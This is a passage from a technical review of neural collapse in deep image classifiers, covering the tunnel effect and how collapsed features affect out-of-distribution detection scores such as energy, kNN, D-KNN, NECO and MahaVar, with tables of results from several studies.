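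The theorem also describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. Súkeník and colleagues therefore trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs and found that the deeper ones were closer to collapse. Training was sometimes unstable, and they reported only the runs that converged.

Networks without residual connections can have optima that are even more compressed. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) places several layers on top of the free features. If deep collapse held in these layers, ten classes would occupy ten directions, because the layers have no bias terms and the class means would be perpendicular to one another. The paper describes a solution with only five directions, which form exactly ten pairs, and each class uses a different pair. The last rectifier then makes the ten classes linearly independent again. Solutions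 of this kind have a lower loss than deep collapse when there are three layers and at least ten classes, or at least four layers and at least six classes.

The same effect appeared in a ResNet-20 with five extra fully connected layers, trained with unusually strong weight decay. In the third of these layers, the class means spanned eight or nine dimensions for CIFAR-10 and five to seven for handwritten digits. This result counts against the equal spacing in NC2 but not against NC1. Súkeník and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, all images of a class still map to a single point in the last layer, and any explanation of why deep layers ignore nuisance changes depends on that property.

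### From collapse to blindness

Suppose that collapse is complete, so that h = μ_y for every training picture with label y. A bright and a dark training picture of a car then have identical features. Over the training set, the features contain no information about any nuisance n that is independent of the label:

$$I(h;n) = 0$$

This is erasure. Complete collapse would therefore achieve on the training set what the information bottleneck account describes, without any explicit penalty on information.

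Like the bottleneck account, the argument covers only properties that varied independently of the label in the training images, so it applies to noise only if some of those images were noisy.

#### New pictures

Detectors and probes are usually used on images outside the training set. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured within-class variance relative to between-class variance for training and test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero for training images but not for test images. Test images varied more than training images in every combination of dataset and network they tried.

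They also argue that we shouldn't expect new pictures to collapse onto the right class means. If new pictures did so however small the training set, a network trained on ten pictures would classify new ones as well as any classifier could. A weaker condition requires only that each new picture land on one of the class means. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, notes that a network could meet this condition while putting every picture in the wrong class. Hui and colleagues found that their networks did not meet even this condition.

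An earlier study, which Yang and colleagues cite, concluded that collapse extends to new pictures and even to new classes. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hui and colleagues speak of collapse only if variability disappears as training continues on a fixed number of pictures. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures, the variability of test pictures fell while that of training pictures rose. A network trained on a large dataset may therefore suppress nuisances in new pictures considerably, but the measurements do not show that it erases them.

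Collapse also does not guarantee good performance on new data. *CÆNL* (2026) describes Hong and Ling's analysis of shallow networks, in which collapse occurred alongside poor generalisation when the data contained little signal about the class.

#### Incomplete collapse

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. Hui and colleagues also found that variability among training images did not always approach zero, for instance in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The ratio they used to measure this variability includes the residual subspace, which may be one reason it stayed higher than the measure used by Papyan and colleagues.

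Incomplete collapse may only make nuisance variation, such as brightness, small relative to the differences between classes, without removing it. Even if every deviation from a class mean shrinks by a factor of 1,000, a linear probe could still separate bright cars from dark ones.

Yang and colleagues showed that such remnants can be informative. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five mixed pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five clusters, but within each cluster the two original classes formed separate groups that were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

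To measure how much of the original labelling survived, they mapped the features of each merged class to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier to predict these groups. On new images, it identified the original class 93% of the time, about as often as a network trained on all ten labels. If only the five merged labels had survived, no classifier could have exceeded 50%.

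The fine structure depended on how different the merged classes were. In a network trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses and trains. When Yang and colleagues merged classes at random instead, the original classes were much easier to tell apart. They also found the structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

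Hui and colleagues got a less favourable result when they merged similar classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish animals from objects, saved copies of it at different stages, and retrained each copy to name eight kinds of animal and object. Copies that had collapsed further ended up less accurate. Hui and colleagues did not report results for linear probes because these performed much worse than retraining the whole network. The contrast with the 93% fits Yang and colleagues' finding that similar classes are harder to separate after training, since a cat and a horse have much more in common than an airplane and a dog.

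Neither experiment measured the effects of brightness, blur or noise. The fine structure may well be weaker for these low-level changes, because two pictures of the same car in different light are more alike than a picture of an airplane and a picture of a dog.

#### Unfamiliar pictures

NC1 constrains where the features of training images land, but it doesn't directly constrain the features of images unlike them. An image with a new kind of noise could land on a class mean, between two class means, or far out in the residual subspace, and some OOD detectors rely on this lack of constraint. Collapse therefore predicts insensitivity to a covariate shift only if the network also treats the shifted images like the training images. A separate experiment has to establish that.

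### Collapse in earlier layers

Several measurements suggest that clustering starts much earlier than the penultimate layer, so a probe or detector may not avoid it by using the layer just before. Hui and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most completely, the second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least.

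*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) reports similar measurements for a six-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. On most of the five datasets, within-class variability fell steadily over the earlier layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept widening through the final layer, so the last layers of these networks mainly moved the classes further apart.

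CIFAR-100 was an exception, because training did not significantly reduce within-class variability there. Parker and colleagues examined only training images, and their measure excludes variation outside the directions of the class means. The results therefore do not show that the early layers discard nuisance variation.

Galanti and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which assigning each training picture to the nearest class mean labels nearly all of them correctly. In sufficiently deep networks, this layer stayed at about the same depth when they added more layers. It moved deeper when they replaced more of the labels with random ones. For an easy task, the later layers of a very deep network therefore receive representations in which the classes are already well separated.

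*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the tightening theoretically in a much simpler setting, with linear networks and data in which all samples are statistically interchangeable. Within-class variability, relative to the spread between classes, is multiplied by a constant factor at each layer. If the factor is 0.8, ten layers reduce the relative variability to 11% of its initial value. The total reduction depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width. Parker and colleagues found that the variability levels off, which suggests that nonlinear networks do not follow this law all the way to the output.

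### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues attached linear probes to every layer of several networks. They found that the early layers made the classes linearly separable and the remaining layers mostly compressed the result. They called these later layers the tunnel and defined its start as the layer where a probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

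| Network | Training data | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy had nearly levelled off by the seventh layer. Over the following layers, the rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, fell to about ten, the number of classes. In ResNet-34, the rank was higher and rose sharply at layer 29 before falling again. Where the ResNet's tunnel starts depends heavily on whether the threshold is 95% or 98%.

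A representation with low measured rank can still carry information in the directions that were not counted. Masarczyk and colleagues counted a direction only if its variance was at least a thousandth of the largest. If a class direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a nuisance direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the nuisance direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance and would not be counted, even if a probe could read the nuisance perfectly.

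The tunnel also hurts performance on other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained new probes on the CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, which is a semantic shift. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell within it, along with the rank. This shows that information about unfamiliar objects became harder to extract linearly, though some of it may have survived in entangled form.

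Tunnels form earlier in training than neural collapse. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, long before the network fitted its training data. Neural collapse therefore tightens clusters in a space that training has already reduced to fewer dimensions.

The trained network depends on the tunnel's layers, even though they have little effect on probe accuracy. Resetting them to their initial weights made the network much less accurate. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes and then on 50 others. When they replaced the late layers from the first stage with those from the second, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64% to 38%.

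### When tunnels form

Masarczyk and colleagues used only 32-by-32-pixel images, so Harun and colleagues tested whether tunnels also appear under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then fitted 8,604 linear probes to the layers, covering each network's original task and eight other datasets, most of which contained new classes.

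The main measure is the accuracy of a probe on the penultimate layer as a percentage of the accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer gives 60% on a new dataset and the penultimate layer gives 45%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. The table gives the averages for several comparisons.

| Condition with the stronger tunnel | Retained | Condition with the weaker tunnel | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
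| No augmentation | 64.26% | Random crops and flips | 78.41% |
| VGG with 17 layers | 69.41% | VGG with 11 layers | 89.19% |
| VGG with five pooling stages, 32-pixel pictures | 64.85% | Same, without the first two pooling stages | 84.40% |
| ResNet-34 | 62.78% | VGG with 11 layers | 87.22% |

The number of classes mattered most in a joint analysis of all the factors. Harun and colleagues also varied it directly, training networks on 10,000 pictures divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding pictures to each class had little effect. Masarczyk and colleagues had already found that VGG-19's tunnel was the same length on CINIC-10 as on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes but far fewer pictures.

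Higher resolution also helped, but less than the other factors by this measure. Increasing it from 32 to 64 pixels made no significant difference, and increasing it to 224 pixels had a small effect. The pooling comparison suggests one reason why small pictures could cause problems. Five pooling stages reduce a 32-pixel picture to a single position, so the last layers have no spatial layout left to represent. Removing the first two stages leaves a four-by-four grid.

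Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80% on average, and only four had little or no tunnel. Since 12 of the networks were trained on CIFAR data, at least 27 of those with strong tunnels were trained on ImageNet-100. Training on a hundred classes of photographs is therefore not enough to prevent tunnels.

By contrast, most of the eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard version with 1,000 classes, had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks had weak ones. These eight networks differ from the other 64 in their classes, amount of data and training methods, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Harun and colleagues conclude that the tunnel starts deeper as the training data becomes more diverse, until it disappears.

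### When late layers should be blind

These findings predict that a deep network will be least sensitive to changes in low-level image statistics when it is trained on a few classes of small images, without augmentation, and training continues long after it has fitted the data. With two classes, complete collapse would leave the features only one direction to vary in. Networks trained on ImageNet-1K should be much more sensitive, partly because 1,000 classes can span up to 999 directions.

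Two earlier results fit this prediction. The last layers of Uselis and Oh's CIFAR-10 network made corrupted objects harder to identify, as a tunnel would, whereas the last layers of Schneider and colleagues' ImageNet network clearly registered the corruptions. But the two groups measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Augmentation should make the deep layers' insensitivity to image changes more selective, because Harun and colleagues found that it preserves information about new classes as well as teaching invariance. A network trained on randomly recoloured pictures might therefore become less sensitive to colour but retain more information about texture and shape than one trained on unaltered pictures.

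The main gap in the evidence is that tunnel experiments test whether probes can classify new objects, which requires many fine distinctions, while estimating how noisy a picture is may require only one. A layer could lose much of its value for recognising new objects and still have a direction that reveals the noise level. To test this, an experimenter could vary the noise within every class during training and then try to decode the noise level from the penultimate layer. If collapse causes the insensitivity to noise, the decoder should do worst on the training pictures and better on new pictures with the same range of noise. If the network has instead learned a general tolerance of noise, the decoder should do about equally badly on both.

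## Whether collapsed features hide shifts from detectors

If neural collapse makes the last layers insensitive to nuisances, it should also make unusual pictures harder to detect. Some studies have found that detectors get worse as features collapse, but others have found that they get better.

Both results are possible because a distance-based detector compares how far an unusual picture is from the training features with how widely normal pictures scatter. Suppose normal pictures scatter by 1 unit around their class mean, and an unusual picture is 3 units away. If collapse reduces the scatter to 0.1 and leaves the unusual picture where it was, the ratio of distance to scatter rises from 3 to 30. If collapse also reduces the unusual picture's distance by a factor of ten, the ratio is still 3, but the distance is only 0.3 units, which larger variation in other directions can easily hide.

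The features of an unfamiliar object are more likely to stay where they were, because training never pulled such images towards a class mean. A slightly noisy photograph of a car still contains most of the evidence that places clean photographs near the car mean, so its features are more likely to move with theirs.

### Collapse and unfamiliar objects

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a 17-layer VGG trained on ImageNet-100. They measured each layer's within-class variability with NC1, which falls as collapse gets stronger. They also measured how often the energy score accepted images of new classes as normal (detection error) and how often a probe misidentified those classes (probe error). Across layers and four out-of-distribution datasets, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77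 with detection error and −0.60 with probe error. More collapsed layers therefore tended to be better for flagging new classes but worse for telling them apart.

This trade-off makes sense because tight clusters make detection easier but leave a probe with fewer of the fine distinctions it needs to tell new classes apart, as in the tunnel experiments.

Harun and colleagues tried to get both benefits by dividing the network into an encoder followed by a projector. In the encoder, an extra loss term resists collapse by pushing each picture's features away from their nearest neighbour. The projector has two layers with weights frozen in the equally spaced pattern of NC2, and it scales its output to length one. The table gives averages over eight OOD datasets.

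| Features | NC1 | FPR95 for new classes | Probe error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.175 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| Projector | 0.393 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary VGG | 0.766 | 94.9% | 49.5% |

The ordinary network doesn't fit the pattern, because it collapsed further than the encoder but detected new classes less well. A projector with one layer instead of two had about the same NC1 as the standard projector, 0.375, but an FPR95 of 87.4%. Collapse therefore predicts detection fairly well across the layers of one network, but much less well across networks. Even the best version accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar pictures.

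Harun and colleagues set out to test only semantic shift. Their closest test of a change in appearance used ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. The projector accepted 60.9% of these pictures and the encoder 67.2%, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-100, where they accepted 48.2% and 98.1%. However, both also accepted about 99% of ordinary aircraft photographs, so artistic style may not explain the small gap on ImageNet-R.

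Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connected better detection with L2 normalisation, which scales each feature vector to length one. Normalising during training also makes collapse happen earlier. In Harun and colleagues' projector, normalisation strengthened collapse, lowering NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393, and improved detection, lowering FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%.

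But normalisation may help for a reason other than tighter clusters. In a follow-up paper, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that it frees the length of the features from the constraints that collapse imposes and so preserves more information in them. Later papers disagree about what the original work showed. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, cite it as evidence that collapsed models detect OOD inputs better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that near-collapsed features make OOD inputs harder to separate and that normalisation partly corrects this.

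Ben Ammar and colleagues also proposed a mechanism by which collapse could help. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and tracked the average features of house numbers and CIFAR-100 pictures. As training went on, these averages became nearly perpendicular to the CIFAR-10 class means. Their score therefore measures how much of a feature vector h lies in the main directions of the training data:

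$$\text{NECO}(h) = \frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|}$$

Here P projects onto the first few principal directions, and a low score suggests an OOD input. An unfamiliar object with 1 unit along these directions and 3 units outside them scores 0.32. A noisy car with 10 units along them and 0.5 outside scores 0.999, almost the same as a clean car. The score depends on unusual images having features that lie outside the class directions, and *BootOOD* (2025) points out that many collapse-based detectors make strong assumptions of this kind.

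### Recovering a signal from the weaker directions

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that collapse hides shifts by concentrating variance in a few directions. In their WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer) trained on CIFAR-10, the main directions of the features held 28 times as much variance as all the others combined. For CIFAR-100, the ratio was 490. Differences along the main directions can then outweigh a small displacement along the others in a kNN distance.

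Their detector, D-KNN, measures the two groups of directions separately:

1. It scales every training feature vector to length one and finds the principal directions.
2. It splits each vector, measured from the overall mean, into a part along the main directions and a remainder.
3. It adds the overall mean back to each part and scales the result to length one.
4. For a new picture, it finds the kNN distance in each of the two sets.
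5. It standardises each distance by subtracting the average for training pictures and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. It averages the two standardised distances.

The fifth step recovers the weak signal. Suppose that the distance for normal pictures averages 0.40 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.020 in the remainder, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A noisy picture has distances of 0.40 and 0.045. Combining the raw distances by Pythagoras' theorem gives about 0.4025 instead of 0.4005, and this difference of 0.002 is too small to notice when normal pictures vary by 0.10. After standardisation, the distance in the remainder is five standard deviations above average. The final score, which is the average of the two standardised distances, is 2.5. Normal pictures score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 if their two distances are independent.

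For CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues used nine main directions, which matches the dimension of the class subspace. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used enough directions to cover 95% of the variance, so the remainder can include some weaker class directions. A gain on these datasets therefore doesn't necessarily come from the residual subspace.

They also offer a proof that the risk of error disappears as collapse becomes complete. Let σ be the standard deviation of the distance for normal pictures, and let Δ be the gap between the average distances of normal and OOD pictures. With a threshold halfway across the gap, the share of normal pictures that the detector wrongly flags is at most

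$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For σ = 0.005 and Δ = 0.1, this is 1%. The bound approaches 0 as σ shrinks, but only because the proof assumes that Δ does not shrink with it. That assumption may fail for noisy photographs if collapse pulls them towards the class mean along with the clean ones. The bound also does not limit how many OOD pictures the detector misses.

### Digits, noise and blur

Peng and colleagues tested D-KNN on handwritten digits, which have both semantic and covariate shift, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which have only covariate shift. The table gives the FPR95 of several scores for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

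| Score | Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | Changed contrast | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2.8% | 81.8% | 87.3% | 85.7% |
| Energy | 0.01% | 81.9% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 43.9% | 59.6% | 75.2% |
| kNN | 31.3% | 31.5% | 47.0% | 68.5% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 24.0% | 43.0% | 68.6% |

D-KNN reduced the share of digits that passed as normal from 31.3% to 2.3%. But the energy score already let through only 0.01%, so the digits were hard to detect only with some scores. This may be because kNN discards the length of the feature vector, which can still affect the logits and therefore the energy.

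The energy and softmax scores detected noise far less well than kNN. The paper's summary reports that D-KNN raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 79.7% to 94.9%, but the lower figure is for the maximum-softmax score. Plain kNN already reached 93.4%, so most of the improvement came from using the features instead of the class probabilities, and separating the directions added only 1.5 points. The penultimate layer clearly registered the noise, even though the softmax and energy scores missed most of it.

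Peng and colleagues did not separate corrupted pictures that kept their correct label from those that lost it, so some of the signal may reflect damage to the evidence about the class. For zoom blur, D-KNN accepted about as many pictures as kNN did, and every score in the table accepted more than two thirds, so not every corruption appears to leave a clear signal in the weaker directions.

Results on other networks were mixed. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN accepted 5.5% of digits and plain kNN 1.6%. On ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 from 57.1% to 54.6%. It helped most with photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, where the rate fell from 62.6% to 47.0%. But the rate rose from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult pictures, and from 11.9% to 15.9% on textures. If shifts in texture mostly affected the weaker directions, D-KNN should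 have done better on textures than plain kNN. Another detector, ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, had a slightly lower average FPR95 of 53.6%.

Peng and colleagues suggest that D-KNN helps more in larger networks because these collapse more completely. The CIFAR-100 averages only partly support this. FPR95 fell by 10.1 points for the WideResNet, but by 5.8 for the DenseNet and 6.2 for the smaller ResNet-18.

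### Making the clusters tighter

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) studied collapse more directly, by tightening the clusters during training and measuring the effect on detection. It used CenterLoss, which penalises the squared distance between a picture's features and the centre of its class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CenterLoss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC for OOD pictures fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

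The detector combined features from the second and fourth of the network's four stages. It computed a Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the uncertainty of the class probabilities. A small network then turned these three values into one score. Ray trained this network on normal pictures, 5,000 real house numbers and 2,000 pictures of pure noise. The test sets contained other house numbers, other pictures of pure noise and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, so training had already included examples of two of the three types of OOD input.

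The difference in the average may also be due to chance, since Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss gave averages between 0.9209 and 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the reported drop of 0.0117 is not much larger than the variation between runs. The result for unfamiliar classes, the one type of OOD image the detector had not seen, is more convincing. There, the five runs with CenterLoss averaged 0.893 with a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.908 for the single run without it.

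Ray suggests, but did not test, that very tight clusters either leave less room for OOD pictures between the classes or make the covariance matrix too unstable for a reliable Mahalanobis distance. Tightness alone would not make detection worse, because if CenterLoss shrank every deviation by a factor of three, for normal and OOD pictures alike, the Mahalanobis distances would stay the same. The first explanation therefore requires CenterLoss to have pulled OOD pictures in by a larger factor than it tightened the normal clusters.

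*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* also links collapse with worse detection. It reports collapsed features in networks trained with LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training. Adding a loss term that accounts for feature distances improved a wide range of detectors. As in Ray's experiment, the network and its training objective changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to weaker collapse alone.

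### Comparing distances to every class

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the geometry of collapse to improve the Mahalanobis distance. A normal picture lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the class means vary a lot. An OOD picture is more often moderately far from all of them. Kim and Yoon scale the features to length one, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ to each class mean, and combine the smallest distance with the variance across classes:

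$$S = -\min_c d_c + \alpha\,\text{Var}_c(d_c)$$

A low S suggests an OOD input, and α sets the weight of the variance. In a simplified case with ordinary Euclidean distances and complete collapse, a normal picture is at distance 0 from its own class mean and distance K from every other class mean. The variance of its squared distances is then $(C-1)K^4/C^2$, or 0.09 for ten classes and K = 1.

On ImageNet, the variance term raised the AUROC, averaged over three networks, from 87.75% to 88.64%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 82.75% to 83.80%. The variance alone reached only 59.91% on ImageNet, so it is useful mainly as a supplement. The gain was about 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and only 0.3 for a transformer with 768. The smaller gain fits the theory, because the means of 1,000 classes cannot be equally spaced as NC2 describes with only 768 features.

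These tests used pictures with new content, and the method's own geometry suggests that it would add little for mild noise. Suppose that the centred features have length one, and that the class means have length R and are equally spaced. Let ρ be the share of the features' squared length that lies in the class subspace. The variance of the squared Euclidean distances is then

$$\text{Var}_c\left(\|h-\mu_c\|^2\right) = \frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1}$$

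If P in the NECO score projects onto the class subspace, ρ is the square of that score. For a noisy car with a residual component of length 0.05, ρ is 0.9975, and the variance is only 0.25% lower than for a clean car with no residual component.

Peng and colleagues' results support this for NECO, which accepted 79.5% of pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with 81.8% for maximum softmax and 31.5% for kNN. They did not test MahaVar, whose Mahalanobis term might still respond to the residual component.

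### What decides whether collapse hides a shift

The type of shift and the choice of score explain more of the disagreement than the degree of collapse. In their test with handwritten digits, Peng and colleagues applied all the scores to the same trained network, so the degree of collapse was the same for each, yet the share of digits that passed as normal ranged from 0.01% to 100%. Energy was the best score in the table for digits but one of the two worst for noise. Most of the evidence that collapse helps comes from unfamiliar objects, the kind of shift where we would expect it to help.

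The degree of collapse still seems to affect which score works best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. For every pair of models, they compared the difference in collapse with the difference in how the scores ranked. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on architecture and training method, and remained significant after they controlled for the models' accuracy on normal data.

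Scores based on class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as collapse increased. In the transformers, which had collapsed much less, the best-performing scores often measured the part of the features outside the main directions. This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' argument that strong collapse makes the weaker directions especially important. The two studies may still be compatible because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used scenes, textures and house numbers as OOD data and did not test noisy or blurred images of the original classes. The transformers had also been pretrained on other data, so they differed from the VGG networks in more than their degree of collapse.

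For VGG networks, the energy and largest-logit scores did best on the OOD datasets most similar to the training data. On less similar datasets, scores that use the geometry of the features were more competitive.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose detectors for a new network from its collapse measurements alone. They fitted their selection method to VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. It recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each network, and the best of these came 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest single score did. However, a random list of the same length would have achieved more than half of that improvement, because it also offers several chances to include a good score. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the method's recommendations did about as well as random lists.

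## Classifiers trained on a single kind of image

In everyday photographs, low-level appearance often helps predict the label. Ships tend to appear with blue water, for example, so representing colour is useful for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Tissue slides all come from a microscope and have similar colours and textures, and these shared properties do not help a classifier tell a tumour from healthy muscle. If training removes whatever does not predict the label, a classifier trained only on slides should lose the features that distinguish a slide from any other kind of picture.

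The kind of image that all the training images share is called a domain. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues offer a proof that classifiers trained on a single domain inevitably discard domain information, and test the consequences on 11 datasets.

### The theorem

The proof rests on six premises about a picture x, its label y and the features z:

1. The picture consists of two independent parts, domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$.
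2. The class features determine the label.
3. The domain features determine a domain label d, which is the same for every training picture.
4. The network computes z from x without any randomness.
5. The features are sufficient, so they keep everything the picture reveals about the label.
6. Among all sufficient features, z minimises the bottleneck objective, written here as $I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y)$.

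The conclusion is that

$$I(x_d;z) = 0$$

By the fifth premise, all the candidates have the same I(z;y), so the objective ranks them by I(x;z) alone. The lowest possible value is I(x;y), which a layer reaches if it outputs only the label. By Achille and Soatto's bound, a sufficient layer can hold at most I(x;z) − I(x;y) bits about anything independent of the label, so this layer holds none. With six equally common tissue types, the label takes 2.58 bits. A layer that also recorded whether the stain was dark or pale, each equally likely, would hold 3.58 bits and have a higher loss.

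Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, had already proved a near mirror image of this theorem for networks trained without labels. If the training task is independent of the labels, a network under the same kind of compression keeps no information about them.

The sixth premise is doubtful for ordinary classifiers, because cross-entropy training does not penalise the mutual information I(x;z). Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. The first premise can also fail, for example when one hospital supplies most of the tumours and stains its slides more darkly than the others do.

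### A domain that never varies

The third premise causes a deeper problem. Mutual information depends on which pictures occur, and the theorem measures it over the training data, where d never changes. A constant has no entropy, so

$$I(d;z) = H(d) - H(d|z) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

for any features whatsoever, including a complete copy of the pixels. The appendix to *Domain Feature Collapse* sets aside variables with zero entropy, but d is such a variable.

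The theorem restricts domain features that vary from slide to slide, such as stain strength. But a detector has to distinguish a slide from a handwritten digit, and none of the training images show that difference.

Like the noise-detecting unit described earlier, a feature that stays constant over the training pictures can be part of a minimal layer. If every slide is pink and purple, a layer with an extra bit that is 1 only for pink and purple pictures still satisfies the theorem, but that bit always distinguishes slides from black-and-white digits.

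The theorem is therefore compatible with both perfect detection and complete failure. Predicting failure would require a further premise about how training treats features that never vary.

### Tests on eleven datasets

The datasets include colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, food, rocks, yoga poses and playing cards. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues held out a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five different selections. The held-out classes served as in-domain OOD inputs, which show only semantic shift. The out-of-domain inputs, which show both semantic and covariate shift, came from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

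They trained three kinds of network on each dataset. The first was a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. The second was a small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a large, varied set of unlabeled pictures. The third was a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls pictures with the same label together and pushes the others apart. They also measured kNN distances in a copy of DINOv2 that had no further training.

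The table gives the average FPR95 for ten of the datasets. Yang and colleagues left out the rocks as an outlier.

| Network | Score | In-domain OOD | Out-of-domain OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | kNN | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Energy | 65.0% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
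| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | kNN | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Contrastive ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 62.3% | 34.7% |
| Contrastive ResNet-50 | kNN | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | kNN | 79.7% | 0.9% |

These figures may use a reversed form of FPR95. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up by the same group, defines FPR95 as the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two papers use the same evaluation software and report almost identical figures for colon tissue. Lower is better under either definition.

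### One network, several scores

The colon tissue results are the most informative about what happened to the domain information. The first three columns come from the ResNet-50, and the last comes from frozen DINOv2.

| OOD pictures | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN | kNN, frozen DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.1% | 16.7% | 12.4% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 41.1% | 27.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
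| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 98.5% | 13.2% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Average of all eight sets | 70.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Held-out tissue types | 61.0% | 40.8% | 40.0% | 67.4% |

(The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits. That figure is actually the maximum-softmax score's average over all eight sets, and its result for digits alone was 38.2%.)

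With the energy score, pictures from other domains were harder to detect on average than unfamiliar types of colon tissue, which is consistent with the predicted blindness. However, the network's penultimate features still contained much of the domain information, because kNN used them to separate most of the other domains from the slides. The energy score did not reflect this information, even though the logits it is based on are computed from the same features.

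We can put a lower limit on that information. Suppose half the test pictures are slides and half come from other domains, so the domain has an entropy of 1 bit. A detector's decision gives 0.57 bits of information about the domain at an FPR95 of 13.2%, and 0.08 bits at 70.7%. The features hold at least as much information about the domain as any decision based on them, so the lower limit is 0.57 bits despite the poor energy result.

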